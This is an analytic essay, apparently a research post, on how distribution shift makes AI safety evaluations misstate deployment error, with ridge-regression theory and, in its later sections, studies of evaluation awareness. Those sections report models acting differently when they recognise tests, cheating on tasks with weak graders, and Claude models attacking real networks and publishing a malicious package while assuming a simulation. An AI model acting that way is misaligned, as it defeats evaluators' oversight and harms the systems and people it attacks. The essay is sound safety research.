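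They study the shortest coefficient vector that fits noisy training data exactly, in a setting where such a fit can still predict well. The training data have k strong directions and a large number of very weak ones. The weak directions absorb the noise, and if there are enough of them, a new input barely picks it up. Suppose the test distribution multiplies the variance of the strong directions by a and the variance of the weak ones by c. Ignoring constant factors, the part of the excess risk caused by noise is then

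a × k/n + c × n/R,

where R is the effective number of weak directions. For the training distribution, a and c are both 1. Mallinar and colleagues focus on this part because the bias was negligible in their experiments.

The shift is malignant if a and c both rise and beneficial if both fall. When they move in opposite directions, the effect depends on R. In one simulation, Mallinar and colleagues used 60 examples and 10 strong directions, doubled the strong variance and cut the weak variance to a tenth. Setting the gap in the formula to zero puts the crossover at roughly R = 324, since the formula ignores constants. The shift is beneficial below the crossover, where the reduction in weak variance dominates, and malignant above it, where the weak directions have little effect. The simulated errors did cross as the number of dimensions grew.

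The amount of training data can also reverse the sign of the gap. Mallinar and colleagues fitted linear models to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested them on altered images. Blurring reduced the variance of the images and lowered the error, while added noise raised the variance in weak directions and raised the error. When they applied both to the same images, the strong directions lost variance and the weak ones gained it. Models trained on 500 images did better on these altered images than on ordinary ones, but models trained on 2,000 images did worse. I find this more worrying for evaluators than the simulation, because a developer who measured the sign on a small model trained with little data would get the wrong sign for the final model.

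The analysis by Mallinar and colleagues assumes that training and test inputs have the same principal directions, which is not true of the photographs. Tang and colleagues allow any test covariance. They find that within the weak directions, only the total test variance matters. If this total is no larger than in training, the error of ridge regression falls as fast as it would without a shift. If it is much larger, the error in some cases can't fall faster than 1/√n. The error on training-like data can fall faster, so more data would then increase the ratio of deployment error to the error in a matched evaluation. The error of principal component regression, which fits only the strong directions, still falls at a rate of 1/n if the true signal lies mainly in them.

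Some papers use "positive distribution shift" for a different operation, in which the developer changes the training mix but keeps the test mix fixed. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exam with 90% European history and 10% Chinese history, where the error on each topic is one divided by the hours spent on it. A student with 100 hours who copies the exam's proportions has an error of 2.0%. Spending 75 hours on European history and 25 on Chinese history reduces it to 1.6%, because the first hours on a neglected topic help the most.

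A practice test with the same topic mix as the student's own studying gives an error of 2.0% however the 100 hours are split, because topics that got less time also get fewer questions. It overstates the better-prepared student's exam error by a quarter and doesn't show that the new study plan is an improvement. A held-out sample of training data has the same weakness when it is used as a safety evaluation and the developer has deliberately trained more on rare tasks.

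*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) finds a similar benefit in ridge regression. Under some conditions, n examples from a shifted distribution give more information about the target than n examples from the target itself, because they put more weight on directions that target examples cover poorly. But the best mix depends on the amount of data. Canatar and colleagues optimised a training distribution of handwritten digits for 30 examples and found that, with larger training sets, it could do worse than the original distribution.

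### Do extra parameters make the gap smaller?

Extra parameters can affect the gap only through M, since they don't change Σ_D − Σ_E. Tripuraneni and colleagues study random-feature regression with no ridge penalty. They prove that if there are more random features than training examples and the overall scales are equal, adding features never widens the difference in error between a harder and an easier test distribution. So when an evaluation is easier than deployment in this setting, a larger model never increases the understatement and may reduce it.

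Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion for a different shift, in which an independent disturbance changes every test input. As the training set grows, the excess risk on training-like inputs goes to zero, but the worst-case excess risk on disturbed inputs stays at a constant level. Error on a matched evaluation would thus fall almost to zero without a comparable improvement in deployment. Adding random features or averaging several models trained from different starting points reduces the remaining error.

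Earlier theory suggested that larger models would do worse under distribution shift. Hao and colleagues cite bounds that get looser as models grow, and arguments that larger models rely more easily on features that correlate with the right answer only by coincidence in the training data. The benefit of extra parameters under ordinary shifts also doesn't extend to adversarial inputs. Another 2024 analysis, by Hao and Zhang, found that they make this kind of model more vulnerable to small input changes chosen to cause errors. Better results under ordinary shifts are therefore poor evidence of how a model will do on a test suite of adversarial prompts.

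In the theory of Mallinar and colleagues, a larger R lets the model tolerate bigger increases in variance in the weak directions, but not in the strong ones. R describes the input data, not the size of the model. When they trained small neural networks on 200 examples, increasing the width from 512 to 2,048 units did not change the pattern of beneficial and malignant shifts. With 2,000 input features the networks followed the linear theory, while with 20 both kinds of shift raised the error. It is therefore unclear which of these results, if any, applies when a developer makes a language model larger.

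Tripuraneni and colleagues also derive a relation that an evaluator could use without knowing M. With no ridge penalty and more random features than examples, the errors of models with different numbers of features lie on a straight line:

deployment error = constant + slope × evaluation error.

The slope is never negative, and at equal scales it is at least 1 if deployment is harder than the evaluation. In that range, the evaluation cannot misrank two of these models. This guarantee covers only models that differ in their number of random features. When there are fewer features than examples, the relation can be far from linear.

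## When does an evaluation put two models in the wrong order?

A developer choosing between two models needs to know which will have the lower error in deployment. An evaluation can badly understate both errors and still rank the models correctly. The ranking is wrong if the move to deployment raises the apparent winner's error so much more than the other model's that the apparent winner ends up with the higher error.

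With M again the mean of δδᵀ, or simply δδᵀ for a model that is already trained, the expected excess risk on test inputs with covariance matrix Σ is tr(MΣ). The excess risk of model A minus that of model B is therefore

tr((M_A − M_B)Σ).

A is better when this expression is negative. The evaluation puts the two models in the wrong order if the expression has opposite signs for Σ_E and Σ_D.

### Routine and unusual tasks

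Suppose every prompt is either routine or unusual, and each type has its own feature, as coding and health advice do in the two-task example. Model A has a squared coefficient error of 0.01 on routine prompts and 1.0 on unusual ones. Model B's errors are 0.25 and 0.09, respectively. If a fraction q of the prompts is unusual, A's excess risk is 0.01 + 0.99q and B's is 0.25 − 0.16q.

| Share of unusual tasks | Excess risk of A | Excess risk of B | Better model |
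|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.24 | A |
| 21% | 0.22 | 0.22 | about equal |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.19 | B |

Both models could come from ridge regression with unlimited data. If both true coefficients equal 1, training only on routine tasks with λ = 1/9 produces model A, which never learns the second coefficient. Training on 70% unusual tasks with λ = 0.3 produces model B.

If 5% of the evaluation's tasks are unusual but 40% of deployment's are, the developer wrongly picks A. If the shares are reversed because the evaluation is a suite of hard cases, the developer wrongly picks B, which has four times A's error in deployment. The same applies to failure rates, because an overall failure rate is also an average over task types weighted by their shares. Different task shares could be one reason why, in OpenAI's harassment figures, GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5 on challenging prompts but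 more often in use.

A big lead on the evaluation can disappear when unusual tasks become somewhat more common. When 5% of tasks are unusual, A's error is a quarter of B's, but by 21% A has lost its lead. The order flips where A's advantage on routine tasks (0.24) times the share of routine tasks equals B's advantage on unusual tasks (0.91) times the share of unusual tasks.

If A were at least as good as B on both types, no mix could reverse their order. But when features overlap, comparing the models one feature at a time isn't enough. For example, if A is now the earlier model whose coefficients are off by 0.5 and −0.5, its excess risk is 0.1 when the features have a correlation of 0.8, and 0.9 when the correlation is −0.8. If B's coefficients are off by 0.5 and 0.45, B is no worse than A on either feature alone, but it has the higher excess risk at the first correlation (0.81) and the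 lower one at the second (0.09).

No covariance matrix can reverse the ranking of models A and B only if M_A − M_B has no positive eigenvalues or no negative ones. Two trained linear models almost never meet this condition. Unless their error vectors are parallel, A is exactly right on some inputs where B is wrong, and vice versa. Some test distribution will therefore reverse the ranking of nearly any pair, so a useful guarantee has to restrict the models, the shift or both.

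### When one error determines the other

In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) consider all the models a developer could fit to data from one training distribution with a ridge penalty, whatever the penalty's strength, the number of examples, the label noise or the convex loss function. They ask when a model's error on the training distribution determines its error on a shifted one, and a lower error on the first always means a lower error on the second.

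Their simplest version assumes normally distributed inputs that have variance 1 in every direction the training data cover and variance 0 in the rest. The test inputs have the same principal directions but other variances. Let β_T be the part of β that lies in the covered directions, and let Σ_0 again be the test covariance matrix. Three numbers describe the shift:

- g is the test variance along β_T divided by the training variance along β_T.
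- k is the average test variance over all the covered directions.
- u is βᵀΣ_0β divided by β_TᵀΣ_0β_T. It equals 1 if the right answers on test inputs depend only on covered directions, and is larger otherwise.

If g = k, the changes in variance are unrelated to which true coefficients are large, and LeJeune and colleagues call the shift task-independent. They prove that for squared error, one risk determines the other for every ridge-regularised fit if and only if g = k. The relation is then a straight line:

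test excess risk = g × training-distribution excess risk + c,

where c is g(u − 1) times the variance of the noise-free outputs on training inputs.

As in the geometry behind the ridge formula, the fitted coefficients are a scaled copy of the true ones plus a random error spread evenly over the covered directions. On training-like inputs, the scaling contributes S to the error and the random part contributes N, for a total of S + N. On the test inputs, the total is gS + kN + c. If g = k, this equals g(S + N) + c, so the split between S and N doesn't matter. If g and k differ, two models with the same training-distribution error can have different test errors.

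In one simulation, the training inputs cover 90% of the directions. The test inputs have variance 2 in 80% of the directions, and the training inputs cover seven eighths of those. This gives g ≈ 1.56 and c = 0.2. A model with an excess risk of 0.1 on the training distribution has about 0.36 on the test distribution, and a model with no excess risk on the training distribution still has 0.2 on the test distribution. That remaining error comes from the directions the training data never covered. It is the same for every model in the family, so it doesn't change their order.

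LeJeune and colleagues ran this simulation with 800 features and 1,000 examples, and the results were close to the line. Individual runs could still deviate from it locally, so at finite size the theorem is little help for ranking two models with almost equal errors.

### A reversal between two ridge fits

We can see what happens when g and k differ by comparing two fits in the earlier example with two features per training example, one unpenalised and one with λ = 0.2. The average test variance is always 1, so k = 1.

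| Test inputs | g | Excess risk with λ = 0 | Excess risk with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Shifted, β among high-variance directions | 3 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Shifted, β among low-variance directions | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The penalty increases S from 0.25 to 0.33 and reduces N from 0.35 to 0.24, so the penalised model does slightly better on training-like inputs. When g is 3, the increase in S counts three times and the penalised model does worse. The last two rows again share both covariance matrices, so we can't tell from the matrices alone whether the evaluation ranked the fits correctly.

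Correlation between features can reverse the order of two models even with unlimited data. LeJeune and colleagues prove that when two fits differ only in their penalty, their errors lie on a line if and only if the learnable and unlearnable parts of the correct output are uncorrelated in the test inputs. Suppose there are two features, both with a true coefficient of 1, and only the first varies in training. In deployment both features have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.8. A fit that gets the first coefficient right has no error on the training distribution and an error of 1.0 in deployment. A fit that shrinks this coefficient by half has an error of 0.25 on the training distribution but 0.45 in deployment, because its error on the first feature partly cancels the error from leaving out the second.

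### What a change of task mix does to the guarantee

Equal training variance in all covered directions is a strong assumption, because real task mixes include common and rare tasks, whose training variances differ. LeJeune and colleagues also prove a version for unequal variances, which requires a single scaling factor to relate the training and test quantities at every level of regularisation. If the two distributions share principal directions, this condition can hold only if the average test variance across directions with the same training variance is proportional to that training variance.

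A change in the task mix usually violates this condition, because it moves variance from common tasks to rare ones or the reverse. So for the type of shift that matters most here, squared error is not guaranteed to rank all ridge fits in the same order in evaluation and deployment.

A narrower family of models can still keep its order, such as ridge fits that differ only in their penalty. With unlimited data and shared principal directions, a smaller penalty reduces the error along every direction that the training data cover, so no test distribution can reverse the order of two such fits.

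Another narrow family is the unpenalised random-feature models of Tripuraneni and colleagues, whose errors on two test distributions lie on the straight line described earlier, even after a change of task mix. The formulas show why. Once there are more features than examples, adding features no longer changes the average fitted coefficients. It changes only one part of the variance, so the error on each test distribution has the form

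constant + (another constant) × n/(N − n),

where n is the number of examples and N is now the number of random features. The two constants depend on the test distribution, but the fraction does not. It falls from 1 for a model with twice as many features as examples to 0.1 for one with eleven times as many. Since a single number separates the models, the two errors rise and fall together.

With fewer features than examples, the line bends because the average fitted coefficients change as features are added. Very small models also predict little better than chance on both distributions, so their two errors are similar. With more features than examples, a small ridge penalty bent the line only slightly. Researchers had already seen such straight lines in trained image classifiers, which partly motivated both theories.

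The guarantee covers only models that differ in size, so it would not help with the more common kind of update, which also changes the training data.

### From one test distribution to another

The theorem of LeJeune and colleagues relates the training distribution to one test distribution, while an evaluator needs to relate two test distributions. If both shifts from training are task-independent, each gives a straight line, and eliminating the training-distribution error leaves a third line. Writing R_E and R_D for the excess risks in evaluation and deployment,

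R_D = (g_D/g_E)R_E + c_D − (g_D/g_E)c_E.

For example, suppose the evaluation is the simulated shift above, with slope 1.56 and intercept 0.2, and deployment has slope 0.5 and intercept 0.1. Then R_D is about 0.32R_E + 0.04. Two models with errors of 0.6 and 0.5 on the evaluation have errors of about 0.23 and 0.20 in deployment. The evaluation exaggerates the difference between them but puts them in the right order.

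Task-independence is a stronger condition than necessary. The evaluation weights the error from scaling by g_E and the scattered error by k_E, while deployment weights them by g_D and k_D. If the ratio k/g is the same for both distributions, the evaluation ranks every pair of fits in the same order as deployment, even if that ratio is far from 1. A test suite and real traffic can therefore both differ from the training data, provided they differ from it in the same way. This is encouraging for evaluations that use real prompts, but a deliberately difficult suite probably has a different ratio from ordinary traffic.

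The argument holds only if all the models come from one training distribution, with the same features and the same true coefficients. Models from rival companies don't meet that condition, nor do models A and B above. Differences in training seem to affect the rankings of language models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings differed at first but became much more consistent after each model had a round of reinforcement learning on the task.

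### Right-or-wrong grading

Most safety evaluations count failures instead of measuring squared distances. The closest case in the theory is a classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of its fitted score and is wrong when the true score has the opposite sign.

For this kind of error, LeJeune and colleagues need only that g, k and u settle to fixed values as the number of features grows. Shifts with g ≠ k are allowed. If P_T and P_0 are the misclassification rates on the training and test distributions, their relation is equivalent to

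tan²(πP_0) = (ku/g) tan²(πP_T) + u − 1.

When P_T is below one half, the right-hand side always rises with P_T, so the classifier that does better on one distribution also does better on the other.

The condition is weaker because shrinkage doesn't change the sign of a score, so halving all of a classifier's coefficients leaves every answer unchanged. Squared error depends on both the scaling of the coefficients and the scattered error, but misclassification depends only on the ratio of the scattered error to the fitted signal. A shift multiplies this ratio by a fixed factor and adds a fixed amount for the uncovered directions.

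The two ridge fits in the last table illustrate the difference. The penalised fit gets the sign wrong slightly less often than the unpenalised fit in all three cases: 27.4% against 27.7% on training-like inputs, 18.8% against 19.1% with β among the high-variance directions, and 38.3% against 38.5% with β among the low-variance directions. Yet its squared error was worse in the high-variance case.

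A shift can preserve the order of two models and still change their error rates. If k is five times g and u is 8/7, a classifier with a 5% error rate on the training distribution has an error rate of about 16% on the test distribution, and one that makes no errors on the training distribution has a rate of about 11.5%. LeJeune and colleagues simulated a shift with these values. They trained ridge and logistic regression on labels that were wrong 20% of the time, and ridge regression on noise-free numerical outputs. All three sets of results followed the same curve.

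Each test rate rises with the training-distribution rate, so an evaluation and a deployment distribution must also rank these classifiers the same way, whatever their values of k/g. If the training variances are unequal, however, this result again requires conditions that hold at every level of regularisation. The theorem's centred scores also make "yes" and "no" equally common, unlike in safety problems where harmful requests or serious failures are rare.

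The result does not extend to every way of scoring a classifier. Logistic loss and hinge loss, two common measures, penalise a wrong answer more the more confident it is. LeJeune and colleagues simulated both under a task-independent shift with u = 1.2, increasing the strength of the fitted signal while keeping the scattered error fixed. The misclassification rates on the two distributions fell together, but the losses did not always move in the same direction.

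Uncovered directions explain this. On the training distribution, a stronger fitted signal makes the correct answers more confident, so the loss keeps falling. On the test distribution, some answers depend on directions the model never learned. The model gets a share of these answers wrong however strong the signal is, and beyond some point, strengthening it adds more loss from confident mistakes than it removes from correct answers. A developer who picks the version with the lowest logistic loss can therefore pick an overconfident one. LeJeune and colleagues recommend misclassification error as the safer measure for choosing between models.

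The guarantee also depends on the ridge penalty. Other penalties, such as the lasso's penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient, shrink large and small coefficients by different proportions. With these penalties, the order of the two models is guaranteed only for task-independent shifts, even for misclassification.

### Choosing the penalty

Tuning the ridge penalty is also a ranking problem. The developer fits a version of the model with each candidate penalty and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. If the validation data resemble the training data rather than the deployment data, the chosen penalty may not be the best one for deployment.

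Patil and colleagues show that this isn't a problem when β is random with no preferred direction. The best penalty is then φ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean squared length of β over the noise variance. This penalty doesn't depend on the test covariance, so it is best for every covariate shift. Averaged over β, this holds for finite samples as well as in the large-sample limit.

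This result has a Bayesian explanation. If the true coefficients and the noise are normally distributed, the ridge fit with this penalty is the average of all possible coefficient vectors, weighted by their probability given the data. That average has the lowest expected squared error in every direction. M for any other penalty minus M for the best one therefore has no negative eigenvalues, which is the condition that rules out a reversal. Generalised cross-validation on the training data would then select the right penalty for deployment too.

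Patil and colleagues warn that signals with no preferred direction are generally unrealistic. For a fixed β, the best penalty can depend heavily on the shift. In the two-fit example, tuning on training-like data always gives a penalty of 0.2, which is the best choice if there is no shift. With a shift, if β lies among the high-variance directions, the best penalty is about −0.075, which lowers the excess risk from 1.23 to 1.07. If β lies among the low-variance directions, the best penalty is about 6.7, which cuts the average fitted coefficients to around a tenth of their true values and lowers the excess risk from 0.31 to 0.18.

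A negative penalty rewards large coefficients. It can help because a fit with more features than examples already shrinks its coefficients on average, and a negative λ removes some of that shrinkage, though it also makes the error more scattered. Patil and colleagues prove that under covariate shift the best penalty is never negative when there are fewer features than examples. With more features than examples and equal training variances, the best penalty is negative if the test variance along β is far enough above the average test variance. This threshold rises with the noise, and in the example it is 1.8 times the average.

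They also tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They computed 1,000 random features for each image, trained ridge regression on 64 images to predict the digit's value as a number, and removed some digits from the test set.

| Digits removed from the test set | Best penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 |

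The size of a shift is a poor guide to the penalty it needs. The largest shift in the table has the highest penalty, although the caption describes a gradual move towards more negative penalties as the shift grows. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the ones weakened the alignment between the signal and the test inputs.

The experiment also doesn't isolate covariate shift. Removing digits selects test images by their correct output, which can change the relation between image and output. For instance, an ambiguous image that could be a 4 or a 9 must be a 9 once the 4s are removed. The result does show that the best penalty can change sign on real images, but the covariate-shift theorem may not explain why.

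Even when β has no preferred direction, the theory guarantees that a random-feature model has the same best penalty for all shifts only in the limit of very many features. Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated that for smaller models, with fewer random features than examples, the best penalty was much larger under a hard shift than on the training distribution. Adding features sometimes increased the error under a hard shift when they tuned each model on the training distribution, but never when they tuned it on the shifted distribution.

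Patil and colleagues prove a similar result for the amount of data in ordinary ridge regression. If the developer tunes the penalty for the deployment distribution and allows negative values, more training data never increases the limiting error, even under regression shift. With a fixed penalty, more data can increase the error even without shift. An updated model trained on more data can therefore do worse in deployment because the old penalty no longer suits it, and a developer who retunes on data resembling the training data may not find the penalty that would fix this.

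## What if the same task gets a different response in deployment?

The gap identity assumes that only the mix of inputs differs between evaluation and deployment. It fails if the right answer to a request changes, for instance because doctors revise their guidance. It also fails if the model answers the same request differently when a real user is asking. In both cases the error on individual inputs changes, so even an evaluation suite with the same task mix as deployment can mislead.

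### Extra terms in the risk formula

Let β_0 be the true coefficients for whatever inputs the model is tested on. Under covariate shift β_0 equals β. When they differ, which is regression shift, the full proposition by Patil and colleagues adds two terms to the excess risk:

- interaction with shrinkage: 2μ βᵀ(Σ_T + μI)⁻¹Σ_0(β_0 − β)
- change in the relation: (β_0 − β)ᵀΣ_0(β_0 − β)

The change term is the error of a model that has learned the training relation perfectly. It is never negative, and more training data can't reduce it. An evaluator can't calculate it by comparing covariance matrices, because they describe only the inputs, while β_0 − β is the change in how outputs depend on inputs. The term could be any size even if Σ_T, Σ_E and Σ_D were identical.

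The interaction term can be negative. In the two-task example, the fitted coefficients were 0.8 for coding and 0.5 for health advice, while both true coefficients were 1. Suppose evaluation and deployment both have an even task mix, but the true health coefficient changes in deployment.

| True health coefficient in deployment | Error without the change | Interaction | Change in the relation | Excess risk |
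|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.145 | 0 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 1.5 | 0.145 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.020 |

In the last row, the penalty had already shrunk the health coefficient to the right value for deployment, so the model does better there by luck.

Regression shift also changes which penalty is best. Patil and colleagues show that regression shift can make the best penalty negative even with fewer features than examples, which covariate shift never does. In one of their simulations, with half as many features as examples, the true coefficients double in deployment. The best penalty is then negative because a negative penalty stretches the fitted coefficients towards their new values.

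### When more training data makes deployment worse

Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, derive the exact risk of ridge regression when the true coefficients change but the input covariance does not. Their simplest case has variance 1 in every direction, and the developer uses the penalty that is best for the training distribution. If β has length 1 and t is the component of β_0 along β, their result can be rearranged as

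deployment excess risk = ‖β_0 − β‖² + (2t − 1) × evaluation excess risk,

where the evaluation matches the training distribution.

More training data always lowers the evaluation error here, from 1 with no data towards 0. It lowers the deployment error if t is above one half, raises it if t is below one half, and leaves it unchanged if t is exactly one half. Nguyen and colleagues call this a phase transition. The ridge fit is zero with no data and equals β with unlimited data, so more data lowers the deployment error only if β_0 is closer to β than to zero. The amount of noise doesn't change the threshold.

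More data therefore increases the deployment error if the true coefficients shrink to less than half their old size, or if they keep their length but turn by more than 60 degrees. After a turn of 70 degrees, the deployment error rises from 1 to about 1.32 as the training set grows, while the evaluation error falls from 1 to 0. Every update that adds data then produces a direction error. The line relating deployment error to evaluation error slopes downwards whenever t is below one half, unlike the straight lines that Tripuraneni and colleagues found under covariate shift, which never slope downwards.

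Patil and colleagues show that more data never increases the limiting error if the penalty is tuned for the deployment distribution. That guarantee doesn't apply here because the penalty isn't tuned that way.

When the features have different variances, the trend in deployment error can reverse as the training data grows. A model needs more data to learn low-variance features. If the relation between features and response changes strongly only for those features, the deployment error first falls and then rises, as the model gradually learns coefficients that no longer apply. If the relation changes strongly only for high-variance features, the error can rise first and fall later. A developer who extrapolates from models trained on little data could be wrong in either case.

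Nguyen and colleagues also tested the theory on small transformers, the neural networks behind language models, which they trained to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. When the final question followed different coefficients from the examples, the errors closely matched the ridge formula. Under a strong shift, adding examples made the answer worse. In a separate test, they scrambled the low-variance components of images of digits and clothing so they no longer matched the labels. When few components were left intact, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate.

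### Is evaluation awareness a covariate shift?

With evaluation awareness, the right answer stays the same and the model's answer changes. The algebra hardly differs, because excess risk depends only on the difference between the two. Suppose that the model's coefficients change by a vector h when nothing suggests a test. Its error vector is then δ in the evaluation and δ + h in deployment, so

deployment excess risk = δᵀΣ_Dδ + 2δᵀΣ_Dh + hᵀΣ_Dh.

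Whether this is a covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is only the task, such as a request for help with a dangerous chemical, the same input gets different responses in evaluation and deployment. The relation between task and failure has then changed, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

If the input is everything the model receives, it includes cues such as file names, exam-style wording or a temptation that seems too convenient. The model's rule for turning inputs into responses is then the same everywhere, and only the cues differ. We can write this as a regression using a variable z that is 0 when test cues are present and 1 when they are absent, with an added feature z × x_i for every original feature x_i. The coefficients on these new features are the entries of h. If every prompt in a suite looks like a test, z is always 0, so the new features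 are all 0 and h has no effect on the evaluation error.

Both descriptions give the same deployment error, but treating the problem as a covariate shift suggests varying the cues as a remedy. More prompts of the same kind won't reveal h, and neither will reweighting them to match the deployment task mix. For example, suppose the task mix is even in both settings and the health coefficient in the two-task model is 0.5 when test cues are present. The excess risk in the evaluation is then 0.145. If the coefficient drops to 0.2 without the cues, the excess risk in deployment is 0.34, but if it rises to 0.8, the excess risk is only 0.04.

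### How well do models recognise tests?

Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify records of the model's work as coming from an evaluation or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. This held for public and private tests, and for capability and alignment evaluations. The copies relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations mislabelled as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

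So z hardly varies in these suites. But a copy prompted to look for a test may detect cues that the working model ignores, so Williams and colleagues also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning. It mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018% in production. Reasoning about the oversight process, which they call metagaming, appeared in 62–76% of samples from these evaluations and 0.12% of production samples. In deployment simulation, which reuses real conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. Deployment simulation removes most of the cues, although simulated tools can introduce errors.

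Weaker models are much worse at telling evaluation from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose, the best score was 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance. These models had mostly been recognising the format of benchmarks, which could still distort an evaluation if their behaviour also depends on that format.

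### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The most direct way to study this is to change the cue and keep the task fixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) did so with four models in English and five Indic languages. A notice that signalled a safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless requests by 3.9. In the notation above, h is larger for harmful requests, which matter most in a safety suite. A cue that did not use the words "test" or "evaluation" also raised refusals.

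Hobbhahn (2025) reported an effect in the same direction in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the evaluation group Apollo Research. Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when their reasoning mentioned a test, whether they suspected a test of capability or of safety. This is only a correlation, and the prompts that look most like tests may also be the ones that most deserve a refusal.

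The results of Nayan and colleagues fit this pattern less well. They gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models under several framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the unaltered requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If models simply behaved better in tests, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance. This comparison doesn't support Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark results as an optimistic upper bound on how safe a model is in use. Any sentence that stresses the stakes may make these models more careful.

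They also found that a model's ability to detect tests poorly predicted most of what else they measured. Only one of 15 correlations between their experiments was significant, and it suggests that models better at spotting tests were also more easily swayed by framing.

Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, can instead behave worse in evaluations than in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation improved its results substantially, while telling it a wrong purpose worsened them. The gap was also largest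 for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose in their reasoning. For instance, an agent that thinks the evaluation is a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in production.

So h can have either sign, and a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin to every score. h can also change from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an experiment with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. One line added to the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

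| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks better in both columns, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. These results come from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a weak grader, and peralice suspects the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. If that is right, much of Fable 5.2's lead comes from recognising the traps.

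Most of these experiments add a sentence to a prompt that may already look like a test, so they measure the difference between an announced test and an unannounced one. They don't measure the difference between an unannounced test and real use, which could be larger or smaller. Hsu and Arnesen do compare evaluations with production, but they have to judge which production situations are comparable.

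Developers' own reports can also leave the size of the effect unclear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic scored audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, tools that read the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This comes closer to measuring behaviour than detecting awareness alone would, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became safer or by how much.

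The same problem can affect capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can find hard-to-locate information for a user.

### A real network mistaken for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, so the tests themselves did real harm. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

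In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. In July Anthropic had largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic changed its view after restarting the model from points in the transcript and editing the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs that the network was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw single tool outputs, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

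How Mythos 5 interpreted its situation seems to have depended partly on the task it was pursuing. This is a problem for the simple cue model above, in which z was a property of the input. Making a test more realistic therefore doesn't guarantee that the model being tested will treat it as real.

The other two incidents Anthropic has studied in depth were different. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. The model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped after realising the network was real, but it carried on in most re-runs.

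Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. In a later simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate is encouraging, but we can't infer from it what they would do on a real network.

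### Ordinary differences in use

A model can also respond differently in deployment for reasons unrelated to recognising a test, such as a different system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. They warn that changes to system prompts during this period make the comparison hard to interpret. If the input is defined as only the user's message, a new system prompt produces a regression shift even though the model hasn't changed.

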